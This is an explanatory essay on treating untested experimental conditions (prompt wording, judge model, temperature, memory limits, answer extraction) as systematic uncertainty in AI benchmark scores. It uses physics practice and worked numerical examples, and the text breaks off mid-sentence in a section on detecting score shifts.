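# Treating untested experimental conditions as systematic uncertainty in AI evaluation results

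## Statistical and systematic uncertainty in an evaluation score

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, a grader marks the answers, and the score is the share marked correct. A benchmark is a set that many people reuse. The score depends on the model and on how the evaluator ran the test, including the wording of the prompt, the choice of grader, and the memory of the machine that ran the model's code. A *condition* is any feature of the test run that could have been different, such as prompt wording, and a *setting* is one value of a condition, such as a particular wording. The *baseline* is the group of settings at which the evaluator measures the main result.

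A model's score of 72% depends on the model, one sentence of instructions, and one grader, but readers take it as a fact about the model alone. Experimental physicists have the same problem with their detectors. They list the conditions that should not affect the result, vary them, measure how much the result changes, and report that change as a separate uncertainty.

Andrey Seryakov's *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* (2025) proposed that AI researchers do the same. Seryakov was responsible for data selection in the SHINE collaboration at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, before he turned to language models. He presents his forum post as an extension of Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers how to calculate the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. Seryakov addresses the error that would remain however many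 questions were used. If a condition that should be irrelevant changes the result, he says the researcher can either report the change as an additional uncertainty or restrict the conclusion to the settings tested.

### What the standard error covers

In an invented example, a team tests a language model on 500 short-answer questions, each written independently of the others. A second language model, the *judge*, compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. The judge marks 360 answers right, so the score is 72.0%.

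The team does not care about these 500 questions as such. It wants to know how well the model handles questions of this kind. Miller therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody has ever seen, which he calls a super-population. A different draw of 500 would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how different. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula for a score *s* on *n* questions is

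SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

The team's standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 68.1% to 75.9%. If the team repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions, about 95% of these intervals would contain the pool's true average, provided there were no other sources of error. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√*n*, halving it takes four times as many questions.

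The formula can understate even the statistical uncertainty it is meant to measure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that error bars of this type are usually much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. They are also too small when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller got a standard error of 0.44 by treating the questions as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. Scores varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10. Collecting more passages or templates still reduces the uncertainty in these cases. The invented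 team has 500 unrelated questions, so it can use the simple formula.

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses next to the score, but practice is inconsistent. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that most error bars in AI companies' charts span one standard error either way, which gives only about 68% confidence, and that many are not labeled as standard errors. He also cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

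### Noise from the questions, noise from the answers

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. That makes two sources of chance in a score: which questions ended up in the test, and which answers the model happened to give. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise and separates them with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

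total variance = variance between questions of the model's average score + average over questions of the variance of its answers.

The first term is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. The second is large when the model's score on the same question varies a lot between attempts.

The team runs its 500 questions several times and finds that the score of a whole pass varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 point, which is the prediction noise. This contributes 0.64 to a total variance of about 4.03 (the square of the 2.0-point standard error, before rounding), so the questions account for the remaining 3.39. Averaging four passes divides the 0.64 by four but does not change the 3.39. The new standard error is √(3.39 + 0.16), or about 1.9 points, and more passes could not reduce it below about 1.8. With 2,000 questions and four passes, it would be about 0.9.

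How much repetition helps depends on the model and the test. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering every question four times halves the total variance. The invented team gets a reduction of only 12%, because its model answers most questions the same way each time.

Wang warns that a handful of whole-pass scores is a poor basis for a standard deviation such as the 0.8. It is far better to measure how much the answers vary on each question and average over the questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five passes, the estimate from whole-pass scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-question estimate.

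Some evaluators report only the variation between passes. That error bar is correct for a claim about performance on exactly these questions, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls *benchmark accuracy* in its *New Report* (2026). The report uses *generalized accuracy* for the broader claim about performance on the wider universe of similar questions. After four passes, the team knows its model's benchmark accuracy to within 0.4 points and its generalized accuracy to within 1.9 points. The same score can also come with different mixtures of noise. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. NIST found that the models' answers varied less between attempts on the table questions, but that those questions differed more from one another.

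Miller advises against removing prediction noise by lowering the *temperature*, the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this can also change the quantity being measured. Suppose a model answers a set of true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. Its average score is 66.7%. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one half and every other question wrong. Its average score rises to 75%. Temperature is therefore an experimental condition in its own right, as Seryakov found when he changed it in an experiment on how a model plays poker.

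### The error that more questions do not remove

To explain systematic error, Seryakov describes measuring the volume of a cube with a ruler. Measuring the same side several times gives slightly different readings, and their scatter shows the statistical uncertainty. But the ruler itself may be wrong. When he taught experimental physics, he bought two rulers at a bookshop whose centimetres had different lengths. A student with only one of them would have had no reason to suspect a problem. If a ruler's centimetre is 1% too long, every side measures about 1% short and the volume comes out about 3% too small, however many times the student repeats the measurement.

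In the invented evaluation the judge is one such ruler. It may be generous with half-right answers, and if so it is generous on every pass and would be generous on 1,500 further questions. An influence like this, which repeats in every measurement made at the same setting, is a *systematic effect*. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the judge's generosity adds 2 points, so that a perfect grader would put the model at 70.0% over the whole pool of questions. The team, unaware of this, goes on computing its 95% intervals from four passes:

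| Questions | Standard error (points) | Share of 95% intervals that contain 70.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 44% |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 1% |

More data narrows the intervals but leaves them centered on the wrong value. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in simulated AI evaluations, intervals computed without accounting for the choice of prompt and judge contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

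Physicists therefore report the two uncertainties separately. Seryakov writes the result as "a+/-st+/-sy", where the value is followed by the statistical uncertainty and then the systematic one. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, describe this form as the usual one in the abstracts and conclusions of particle physics papers. They explain that the statistical part will fall as more data come in, while some components of the systematic part will not. Readers can therefore use the two numbers to judge whether running the experiment for longer is worth the money, or whether the result is already "systematics limited". The team can so far report 72.0 ± 1.9, but has no figure for the systematic uncertainty. If that uncertainty is well above 1.9, another 1,500 questions would reduce the total uncertainty too little to be worth the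 money.

The distinction between statistical and systematic uncertainty is a little less clear in practice. Junk and Lyons point out that quoted systematic uncertainties usually shrink as an experiment collects data, though more slowly than statistical ones, partly because physicists use some of the new data to measure how the apparatus behaves. An evaluator can similarly have people regrade a sample of the judge's decisions. Enlarging that sample gives a better estimate of how generously the judge grades, but only adding questions for the same judge to mark does not.

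Machine-learning researchers also distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty (randomness that no further information removes) from *epistemic* uncertainty (ignorance that more information could reduce). Seryakov, answering a reader, equated aleatoric with statistical uncertainty and counted systematic uncertainty as part of epistemic. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), most of the literature also links aleatoric uncertainty with the statistical kind. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, reject the equation because "statistical" and "systematic" describe where an uncertainty comes from, while "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe whether it can be reduced. Their scheme suits the example better. The variation in the model's answers to a single question is aleatoric. The 1.9 points are statistical but also epistemic, since they express ignorance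 about an average and shrink as questions are added. In machine learning, "epistemic" usually refers to doubt about a trained model's parameters, whereas Seryakov is concerned with what the experimenter did to the model.

### Effect, uncertainty and mistake

Barlow, in *Systematic Errors* (2002), compares two textbook definitions of systematic error. The first is the uncertainty in estimating some effect, such as the efficiency of a detector. The second is a reproducible inaccuracy caused by faulty equipment, calibration or technique. Most physicists would accept either, he remarks, but the two are incompatible because the second describes a mistake. He therefore separates three terms. A *systematic effect* is the influence itself, and a *systematic uncertainty* is the experimenter's uncertainty about its size. A *mistake* results from neglecting the effect, and the experimenter should find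 and correct it rather than cover it with an error bar.

His example is a steel rule calibrated at 15 °C and used in a warmer laboratory. The steel expands, so the rule gives lengths that are too short.

- If the experimenter knows both temperatures and how fast steel expands, she can correct every reading. The effect was real, but its size is known exactly and no systematic uncertainty remains.
- If she never thinks of expansion, she has made a mistake. With luck a consistency check will produce a discrepancy and she will work out the cause.
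- If she knows about expansion but nobody wrote down the temperature, and she can say only what the laboratory is like to within a few degrees, she has a systematic uncertainty.

The team could be in any of these positions with its judge. If human graders had established precisely how many points the judge's generosity adds, the team would subtract them. If the team has never considered whether the judge is generous, its 72.0 ± 1.9 contains a mistake of unknown size. If the team knows that judges differ in strictness but doesn't know exactly how strict its own is, it is in the same position as the experimenter without a temperature record, and it should report a second number for the systematic uncertainty.

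Barlow and Seryakov differ on how to arrive at that number. Seryakov says that physicists call the evaluation of systematic errors "an art", with no mathematical foundation, and he declines to say exactly how to turn a set of variations into an uncertainty. Barlow calls it a widespread myth that the standard techniques stop working when errors are systematic. He writes that the ordinary rules for combining uncertainties still apply, as long as the physicist handles correlations carefully. They are partly describing different stages of the work. Seryakov had no formula for deciding whether to distrust a ruler from a bookshop, but an experimenter who knows roughly how far rulers differ can calculate the resulting uncertainty.

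Repeating a measurement doesn't reveal the size of a systematic uncertainty, because the same error affects every repetition. Barlow instead considers the collection that the equipment came from. A resistor marked 100 ± 10 ohms might really have a resistance of 106 ohms every time anyone uses it, but resistance varies among resistors with the same mark. Similarly, the team's judge comes from the collection of language models that a competent evaluator might have picked, and the team can grade the same answers again with a few others. Some sources of error have no such collection to sample from. Barlow's example is a theoretical calculation that leaves out small terms and would give the same result however often anyone repeated it. He accepts that the physicist has to rely on a subjective estimate in such cases.

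## Listing the conditions and deciding which should not matter

The invented team easily noticed that its choice of judge was a condition, because graders are well known to differ in strictness. Most conditions are harder to notice, because somebody set them long ago in a line of code or nobody ever made a decision about them. Seryakov tells researchers to write down every arbitrary choice in the set-up, but he offers no procedure for finding these choices, because each experiment is unique and its designer has thought about it more than anybody else.

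Designers overlook things all the same, so it helps to search in a fixed order. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, writing for people who test American military systems, starts from a diagram of the system and treats each component, and each connection between components, as a possible source of conditions. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, did something similar for eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They write a benchmark score as a chain of functions:

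score = *A*( *E*( *I*( *m*, *P*( *D* ) ) ) )

The prompt specification *P* turns the dataset *D* into text, the inference procedure *I* runs the model *m* on that text, *E* extracts and scores the answers, and *A* combines the scores into one number. The people who designed or ran the test chose every component except *m*.

The list of conditions has to come from the code and from a log of the exact text that reached the model, because published descriptions leave too much out. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine items per benchmark, such as the prompt template and the rule for counting invalid answers, and could not recover 44 of the 72 items from the documentation alone. For the CyberMetric benchmark, the paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script in effect always takes the model's most likely word. One model's score differs by 40 points between the two settings.

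### From the question set to the average

The list of conditions starts with any questions dropped from the test set. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, it ran only 477 of them because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower a score of 70% to 67%. The answer key belongs on the list too. Berriche and colleagues ran an automated check on 998 questions where most models disagreed with the key, and it confirmed 238 errors in the key.

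The next condition is the prompt. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found that each used different instructions. Many prompts also contain a few worked examples, whose order is another condition. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the examples' original order gave the lowest score.

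A system prompt often precedes the user's message, and the evaluator may never have read it. Many models' templates write today's date into this prompt, and *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that scores change with the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) audited eleven evaluation packages and found that none fixes the date by default.

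Sampling covers everything about how the model generates text, including the rule for when it stops. The four GPQA-Diamond libraries have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that papers on reasoning models also differ in temperature, number of repeats and hardware. A cybersecurity benchmark in Berriche and colleagues' audit ends each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so its answers were blank, and its score rose by 85.9 points when it was allowed to finish.

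The system that runs the model can also affect its score. Verma cites an experiment by Pape and colleagues (2026) that changed only the inference engine, the program that executes the model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by up to 16.6 points across five engines. An evaluator who rents the model from a hosting company may not know which engine it runs on. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers off before their advertised limit and others returned errors under heavy use.

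If the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, the harness supplies its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The agent also needs a computer, with some amount of memory and a time limit. O'Brien's advice to include the connections helps here, because some conditions don't appear in any configuration file. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, mentions that the company's pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though Anthropic has not measured the effect.

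Once the model has answered, a program usually has to find the answer in the text. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of GSM8K outputs. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for phrases like "answer is" and for equals signs gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from an intermediate step.

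If a judge grades the answers, its model and instructions are also conditions. For example, the instructions may or may not allow "Fancy Bear" when the answer key says "APT28", another name for the same hacking group. Two of the cybersecurity benchmarks have different rules for such cases, and scores under the various rules differ by up to 70 points.

The last condition is how the average is computed. On one task, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark's code excludes unreadable answers, so it reports 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

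Several of these examples are clearly mistakes that no sensible evaluator would average over. They still belong in the inventory, because the evaluator has to examine an entry to find out whether it is a mistake.

### Three classes

A list like this soon has too many combinations to test. Ten conditions with three settings each make 59,049, and O'Brien warns that even a simple system has more than anyone can try. Most conditions don't need a full set of variations, but the evaluator has to decide which ones do.

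Which conditions should not matter depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring before they run any tests. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

The invented team might claim, "This model correctly answers about 72% of short questions of this kind when asked plainly and given no tools." For each condition, the team then imagines a different setting and asks how, if at all, the claim would have to change.

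- If the sentence can stand as it is, the condition is irrelevant to the claim, and the team varies it. No reader cares whether the instructions began with "Answer" or "Please answer".
- If the sentence needs an extra phrase, the condition is part of the claim, and the team fixes it and states it. An example is compressing the model's weights to save memory. Verma found that a compressed Qwen3-14B did about as well as the original on MMLU but solved five fewer of 164 programming problems.
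- If the sentence needs a different verb, the condition changes what the test measures, and the team reports separate results. With four options to choose from, the model would be recognising correct answers, whereas now it has to produce them.

When the team is unsure whether a condition should matter, it can imagine that a rival changed that condition and got a much lower score, and ask whether this would count against the claim. It would if the rival had only reworded the instructions. But if the rival had allowed the model one attempt with no room to reason, the team could fairly reply that this was a different test.

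Different evaluators can put the same condition in different classes. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test whether a model follows an answer format, so they graded answers by meaning and ignored the format. A company whose software has to read the model's output would care about the format and include it in the claim.

Messing has a stricter rule for prompts. Two wordings count as variants only if they share the same task or grading rubric, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. One of his five MMLU prompts broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were unfinished. Across the other four prompts, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If he had kept the fifth prompt and marked the unfinished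 responses wrong, that share would have been 70%.

Messing's rule also splits the four GPQA-Diamond prompts into two groups, because only two tell the model to think step by step. This instruction may have little effect on a model that reasons at length anyway. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and got averages from 74% to 80%. The benchmark's 198 questions are too few to distinguish these averages.

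It is harder to decide whether the scoring method should matter. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can let the model write an answer and look for the letter, or can select the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) treats these methods as equally defensible settings of one test, and does the same for different option orders and prompt formats. Across 26 combinations of these settings, one model scored from 31% to 89% on the same 3,679 questions. Changing the scoring method made more correct answers wrong than changing either of the other two conditions.

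Scoring written answers and scoring answer probabilities measure different things under Messing's rule, and the evidence from Berriche and colleagues supports him. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% on probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Two labelled scores would each be useful to some readers, whereas an error bar from 31% to 89% would be nearly useless. Some of the gap could also come from a scoring mistake. Verma scored one model by the probability of the answer letter at a position where the chat format did not reliably put it, and got 21.1%, close to guessing. Three compatible methods gave between 75.2% and 77.2%.

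The team should sort its list before it sees how much any condition changes the score. Restricting the conclusion, one of Seryakov's two responses to a condition that turns out to matter, is always possible and always makes the error bar smaller, so a researcher who decides afterwards has a reason to prefer it. The restricted claim may be honest, but few people want to know how a model does with one particular sentence of instructions and one particular judge.

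Here is the invented team's list. It runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Stage | Baseline | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | 500 questions, none left out | State |
| Prompt | One sentence of instructions | Vary the wording |
| System prompt | Template adds today's date | Vary the date |
| Sampling | Developer's recommended temperature, 1.0 | State |
| Sampling | At most 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer | Check that answers finish, then state |
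| Serving | One inference engine, uncompressed weights | Vary the engine, state the weights |
| Harness | No tools, one call per question | State; report any run with web search separately |
| Machine resources | Model runs no code | Nothing to vary |
| Extraction | Judge reads the whole answer | Nothing to vary |
| Judge | One model, one grading instruction | Vary the model |
| Averaging | Mean of four passes, blanks count as wrong | State; report "best of four" separately |

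The last row follows a warning from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Giving credit when any of several attempts succeeds measures something different from the average success rate, even though both are percentages.

### How much memory should an agent have?

In Anthropic's experiment, one condition moved from one class to another as its value changed. The company was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands, and its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

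The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Each task runs in a container, a walled-off portion of a machine, with separate settings for the resources it is guaranteed and the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a task. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

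Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no limit.

From 1x to 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score did not change significantly (*p* = 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time). The score would have risen by 3.7 points if every task rescued from an error had succeeded, but most of the agents on those tasks were already heading for a wrong answer and went on to give it.

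Above 3x, the pattern reversed. Infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Tasks that no longer hit those errors can account for at most 1.6 points of the gain, so the rest must come from tasks that had not counted as infrastructure errors at 3x. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run heavy test suites, and some of those approaches worked. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher than at 1x (*p* < 0.01).

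For example, one task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task rewards using few resources or making good use of plentiful ones. Anthropic considers both abilities worth testing, provided the evaluator says which one the score reflects.

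So between 1x and 3x, memory is irrelevant to a claim about programming ability. An evaluator can pick any value in that range and treat the variation in score across it as uncertainty. Beyond 3x, memory is part of the claim, and "solves 60% of these tasks" needs "with unlimited memory" after it. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount and a limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench set the resources for its version 4.0 the same way.

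The boundary at 3x is uncertain. A *p*-value of 0.40 does not show that the effect is zero, and Anthropic puts the spread of scores over the moderate range at just under 2 points, so a larger experiment might find a real difference there and move the boundary down. The boundary will also depend on the benchmark. When Anthropic varied memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the score at 5x was only 1.54 points higher than at 1x. Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction but of different sizes, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models.

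Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched, because ordinary statistical intervals already span 1 to 2 points and the effect of resources adds to that. This seems a reasonable rule of thumb for agent benchmarks, but even a 5-point gap would be unreliable if one laboratory had enforced resource limits strictly and another had removed them.

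Limits on answer length follow the opposite pattern, affecting scores when they are low but not when they are high. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens. At 256 it scored 51.6%, because more than half its answers were cut off. At 1,024 it scored 93.3%, and raising the limit to 4,096 changed only seven of 1,319 answers. The invented team can check whether its own limit is low enough to matter by trying a few widely spaced values on questions outside the 500. A small pilot like this helps classify a condition correctly without revealing how the main result will change.

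### Temperature

The team's table treats temperature as part of the claim, but Seryakov would vary it because of his poker experiment. He gave Llama 3.1 8B a weak hand against a single opponent and told it only the opponent's name. He ran the scenario 400 times with each name and 1,000 times with no name, and recorded how often the model raised.

He began with one male and one female name, saw a difference, and concluded that the model was sexist. When he tested ten names, sex no longer explained the differences. The model played aggressively against Charlotte, for example, but much less so against Emma. He then raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, and the model favoured and disfavoured different names, sometimes in the opposite direction, rather than betting more extremely overall as he had expected. He could still conclude that an opponent's name affects how the model plays, but any claim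 about a particular name had to specify the temperature.

Some of that reshuffling may be due to chance. With 400 runs, the standard error on a raise rate can be as large as 2.5 points, and Seryakov's significance plots compare each name with the no-name version, not one temperature with the other. But his argument for varying temperature doesn't depend on the exact list of names. His claim was about the model's attitude to names and didn't mention temperature, so a result that held only at 0.7 would have been misleading.

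Messing treats prompt wordings as a random draw from all the wordings an evaluator might have written, but he treats temperature as a deliberate choice, which he compares to a "dose". A doctor who tests a drug at 10 and 20 milligrams wants to know what each dose does, so the doctor doesn't average the two results and call the difference an uncertainty. Messing recommends reporting the main figure along with how sensitive it is to temperature. In his own safety data, temperature had a negligible effect on the average.

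Both approaches fit the sorting rule once the claim is clear. If the claim is about the model as people normally use it, temperature has a natural value that the evaluator should state, but if the claim is meant to hold however anyone runs the model, temperature is as arbitrary as the wording. Published scores are harder to compare when one library's default temperature is 0 and another's is 1, because nobody chose the temperatures deliberately and the reader has to treat the difference as one more unknown. Sometimes the evaluator can't choose the temperature. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only the default of 1.

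### When the best prompt is the point

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator wants to measure typical performance. An evaluator who asks whether a model could help with a cyberattack wants to know how well it does when someone prompts it skilfully. A 60% score from a clumsy prompt is then no reason to doubt that the model can reach 75%. Because the evaluator is measuring the upper end of the scores across prompts, their spread no longer counts as an uncertainty.

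In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues define average and maximum performance. Average performance is the mean score over a set of instruction templates, and they recommend it to developers presenting a new model. Maximum performance is the score of the best template in the set. It suits a company building a product around one fixed template, since the company will use the best template it can find.

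The International Network similarly separates producing answers from grading them. Grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about its ability. For agents, however, Epoch AI warns that tuning a harness separately to each model risks tuning it to the test and makes models hard to compare. It suggests using a standard harness to compare models and leading commercial products to find the limit of what models can do.

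Taking the maximum introduces a new error. Suppose the invented team tries five equally good wordings. Chance in the answers gives the score from a single pass over the same questions a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the best of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. The team would report a score about 0.9 points too high and believe it had found a better prompt. Messing describes the same effect on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Testers tried 27 private versions of Llama 4 there before launch, and only the top scorer's result appeared. He estimates that picking the best of 27 can add about 45 rating points from voting noise alone, enough to reverse the order of neighbouring models.

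The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure it on another. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, and asks evaluators to record every version they tried. If the invented team kept a quarter of its 500 questions for the final score, it would have 125, and the standard error for a single pass would double from 2.0 to 4.0 points. The Network says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentages, so the team could tune on 100 questions and keep 400 for the score.

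Even then, the figure is only the best score among the prompts the evaluator tried. A better prompt may exist, so the true value is more likely to be above the figure than below it, and a symmetrical error bar would misrepresent that uncertainty. The judge and the inference engine are still irrelevant conditions in such a study, so the evaluator has to vary them as usual. Choosing the judge that gives the highest score would provide no information about the model.

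## Varying a condition and testing whether the score really moved

Before the hypothetical team changes anything, it reads the logged text sent to the model and finds a condition missing from its list. The test software puts a few worked examples before every question, always in the same order. The team has to mention the examples in its claim, but no reader would care about their order, so the team adds the order to the conditions it will vary.

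The team writes four more wordings of the instruction and picks four more orders of the examples. It changes only one wording or order from the baseline at a time and runs the same 500 questions four times. With the baseline, that makes nine set-ups, 36 passes and 18,000 answers. The team shuffles the passes instead of finishing one set-up before starting the next, so that any drift over the days isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

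| Condition | Baseline | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 72.0 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 73.1 | 2.2 |
| Order of examples | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 0.7 |

The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest. The differences between the scores in the table are not necessarily noise, even though every score is within 1.9 points of 72.0 and the team calculated a standard error of 1.9 points for its result.

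### The error on a shift

The 1.9 is the wrong figure for comparing wordings. Most of it comes from chance in which 500 questions were selected, and every wording was tested on the same 500. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the differences between them stay the same.

A *shift* is the change in the score when one condition moves from its baseline setting. If the two scores have standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the error on the shift Δ is

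σ_Δ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the scores, meaning how closely chance moves them up and down together. For the team, each squared error is 3.55, of which 3.39 comes from the questions and 0.16 from randomness in the answers. Suppose the two wordings share all of the luck with the questions. Then ρσ₁σ₂ is 3.39, ρ is about 0.95, and σ_Δ² is 3.55 + 3.55 − 6.78 = 0.32. The error on the shift is 0.57 points. Someone who forgot the last term would get 2.7. The second wording's shift of −1.1 points is about 1.9 standard errors by the correct calculation and 0.4 by the careless one.

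Barlow likewise warns physicists that when they analyse data in two ways, the results should differ by much less than the statistical error, because the two analyses share most or all of their data. A difference below the statistical error is therefore not necessarily small.

He works out the case where the second analysis uses only a subset of the data. The full-sample average contains the subset, and the covariance between the two averages comes out as exactly σ₁², the squared error of the full sample. So ρ = σ₁/σ₂, and the formula collapses to a subtraction:

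σ_Δ² = σ₂² − σ₁².

Suppose the team suspects that 100 of its questions have leaked into the model's training data, and it recomputes the baseline score on the other 400. The error is 1.9 points on the full score and 2.1 on the subset score, so the error on the difference is only about 0.9. A fall of 2 points would deserve attention, even though it is about the same size as the error on either score. As the subset grows towards the full set, the error on the difference falls to zero.

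For the wordings, the error of 0.57 points assumes that a rewording helps or hurts every question about equally. It may instead help some questions and hurt others, in which case the choice of questions matters again. Wang applies the law of total variance to the difference between two scores just as he does to a single score, splitting the variance into a part from how the true difference varies between questions and a part from randomness in the answers. If the effect of a rewording varied across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would add 10/√500 = 0.45 points in quadrature (square both errors, add them, take the root), and the error would rise from 0.57 to 0.72. The error is 0.57 when testing whether the score moved on these 500 questions, and 0.72 when testing whether it would move on the whole pool.

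The team can calculate the error for the whole pool directly, without guessing at ρ or the 10 points. For each question, it averages the four answers under each wording and subtracts one average from the other. It then divides the standard deviation of the 500 differences by √500. To do this, the team needs to keep results for every question, not just the totals.

Sharing questions and repeating passes work best together. Wang compares two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate error bars and one answer per problem, the models must differ by 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Pairing the results by problem or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain is larger when the models are more alike. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the question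 part of the error on the difference was only about a sixth of the answer part. One model under two wordings is probably a similar case, so extra passes should make the team's estimate of a shift much more precise, even though they barely reduced the 1.9.

### Testing five settings at once

The largest gap in the table, between the second and fifth wordings, is 2.2 points, or 3.9 times the error on a shift. But five wordings make ten pairs, and the team picked this one after seeing the scores because its gap was the largest. To judge whether the gap is real, the team needs to know how large the largest of ten gaps would typically be if wording had no effect on the scores.

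Five random draws from the same normal distribution have an average range of 2.33 standard deviations. After four passes, the answer noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so noise alone should produce a range of about 0.93 points. The scores for the different example orders have a smaller range than that.

The studentised range test divides the range by the noise on a single score, which gives 2.2/0.4 = 5.5 for wording and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for order. With five settings and no real effect, this ratio exceeds 3.86 in only 5% of experiments. The team can therefore conclude that wording moves the score, but it has no evidence that order does.

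The critical value of 3.86 applies when the noise is well known, as when the team estimates it from the answers to each question. If the team had only the scatter of four whole-pass scores at each of five settings, the critical value would be 4.37. The ratio for wording exceeds that value too. If the effect of wording varies between questions by the 10 points supposed above, the noise per setting is 0.51 and the ratio is 4.3, which still exceeds 3.86.

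The result for order is weaker than it sounds. In Verma's experiment, described earlier, the order of the examples mattered enormously. For the team's model it evidently doesn't matter that much, but an effect of half a point could easily hide in the noise. The number of passes needed at each of two settings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift Δ at the 5% level, is about

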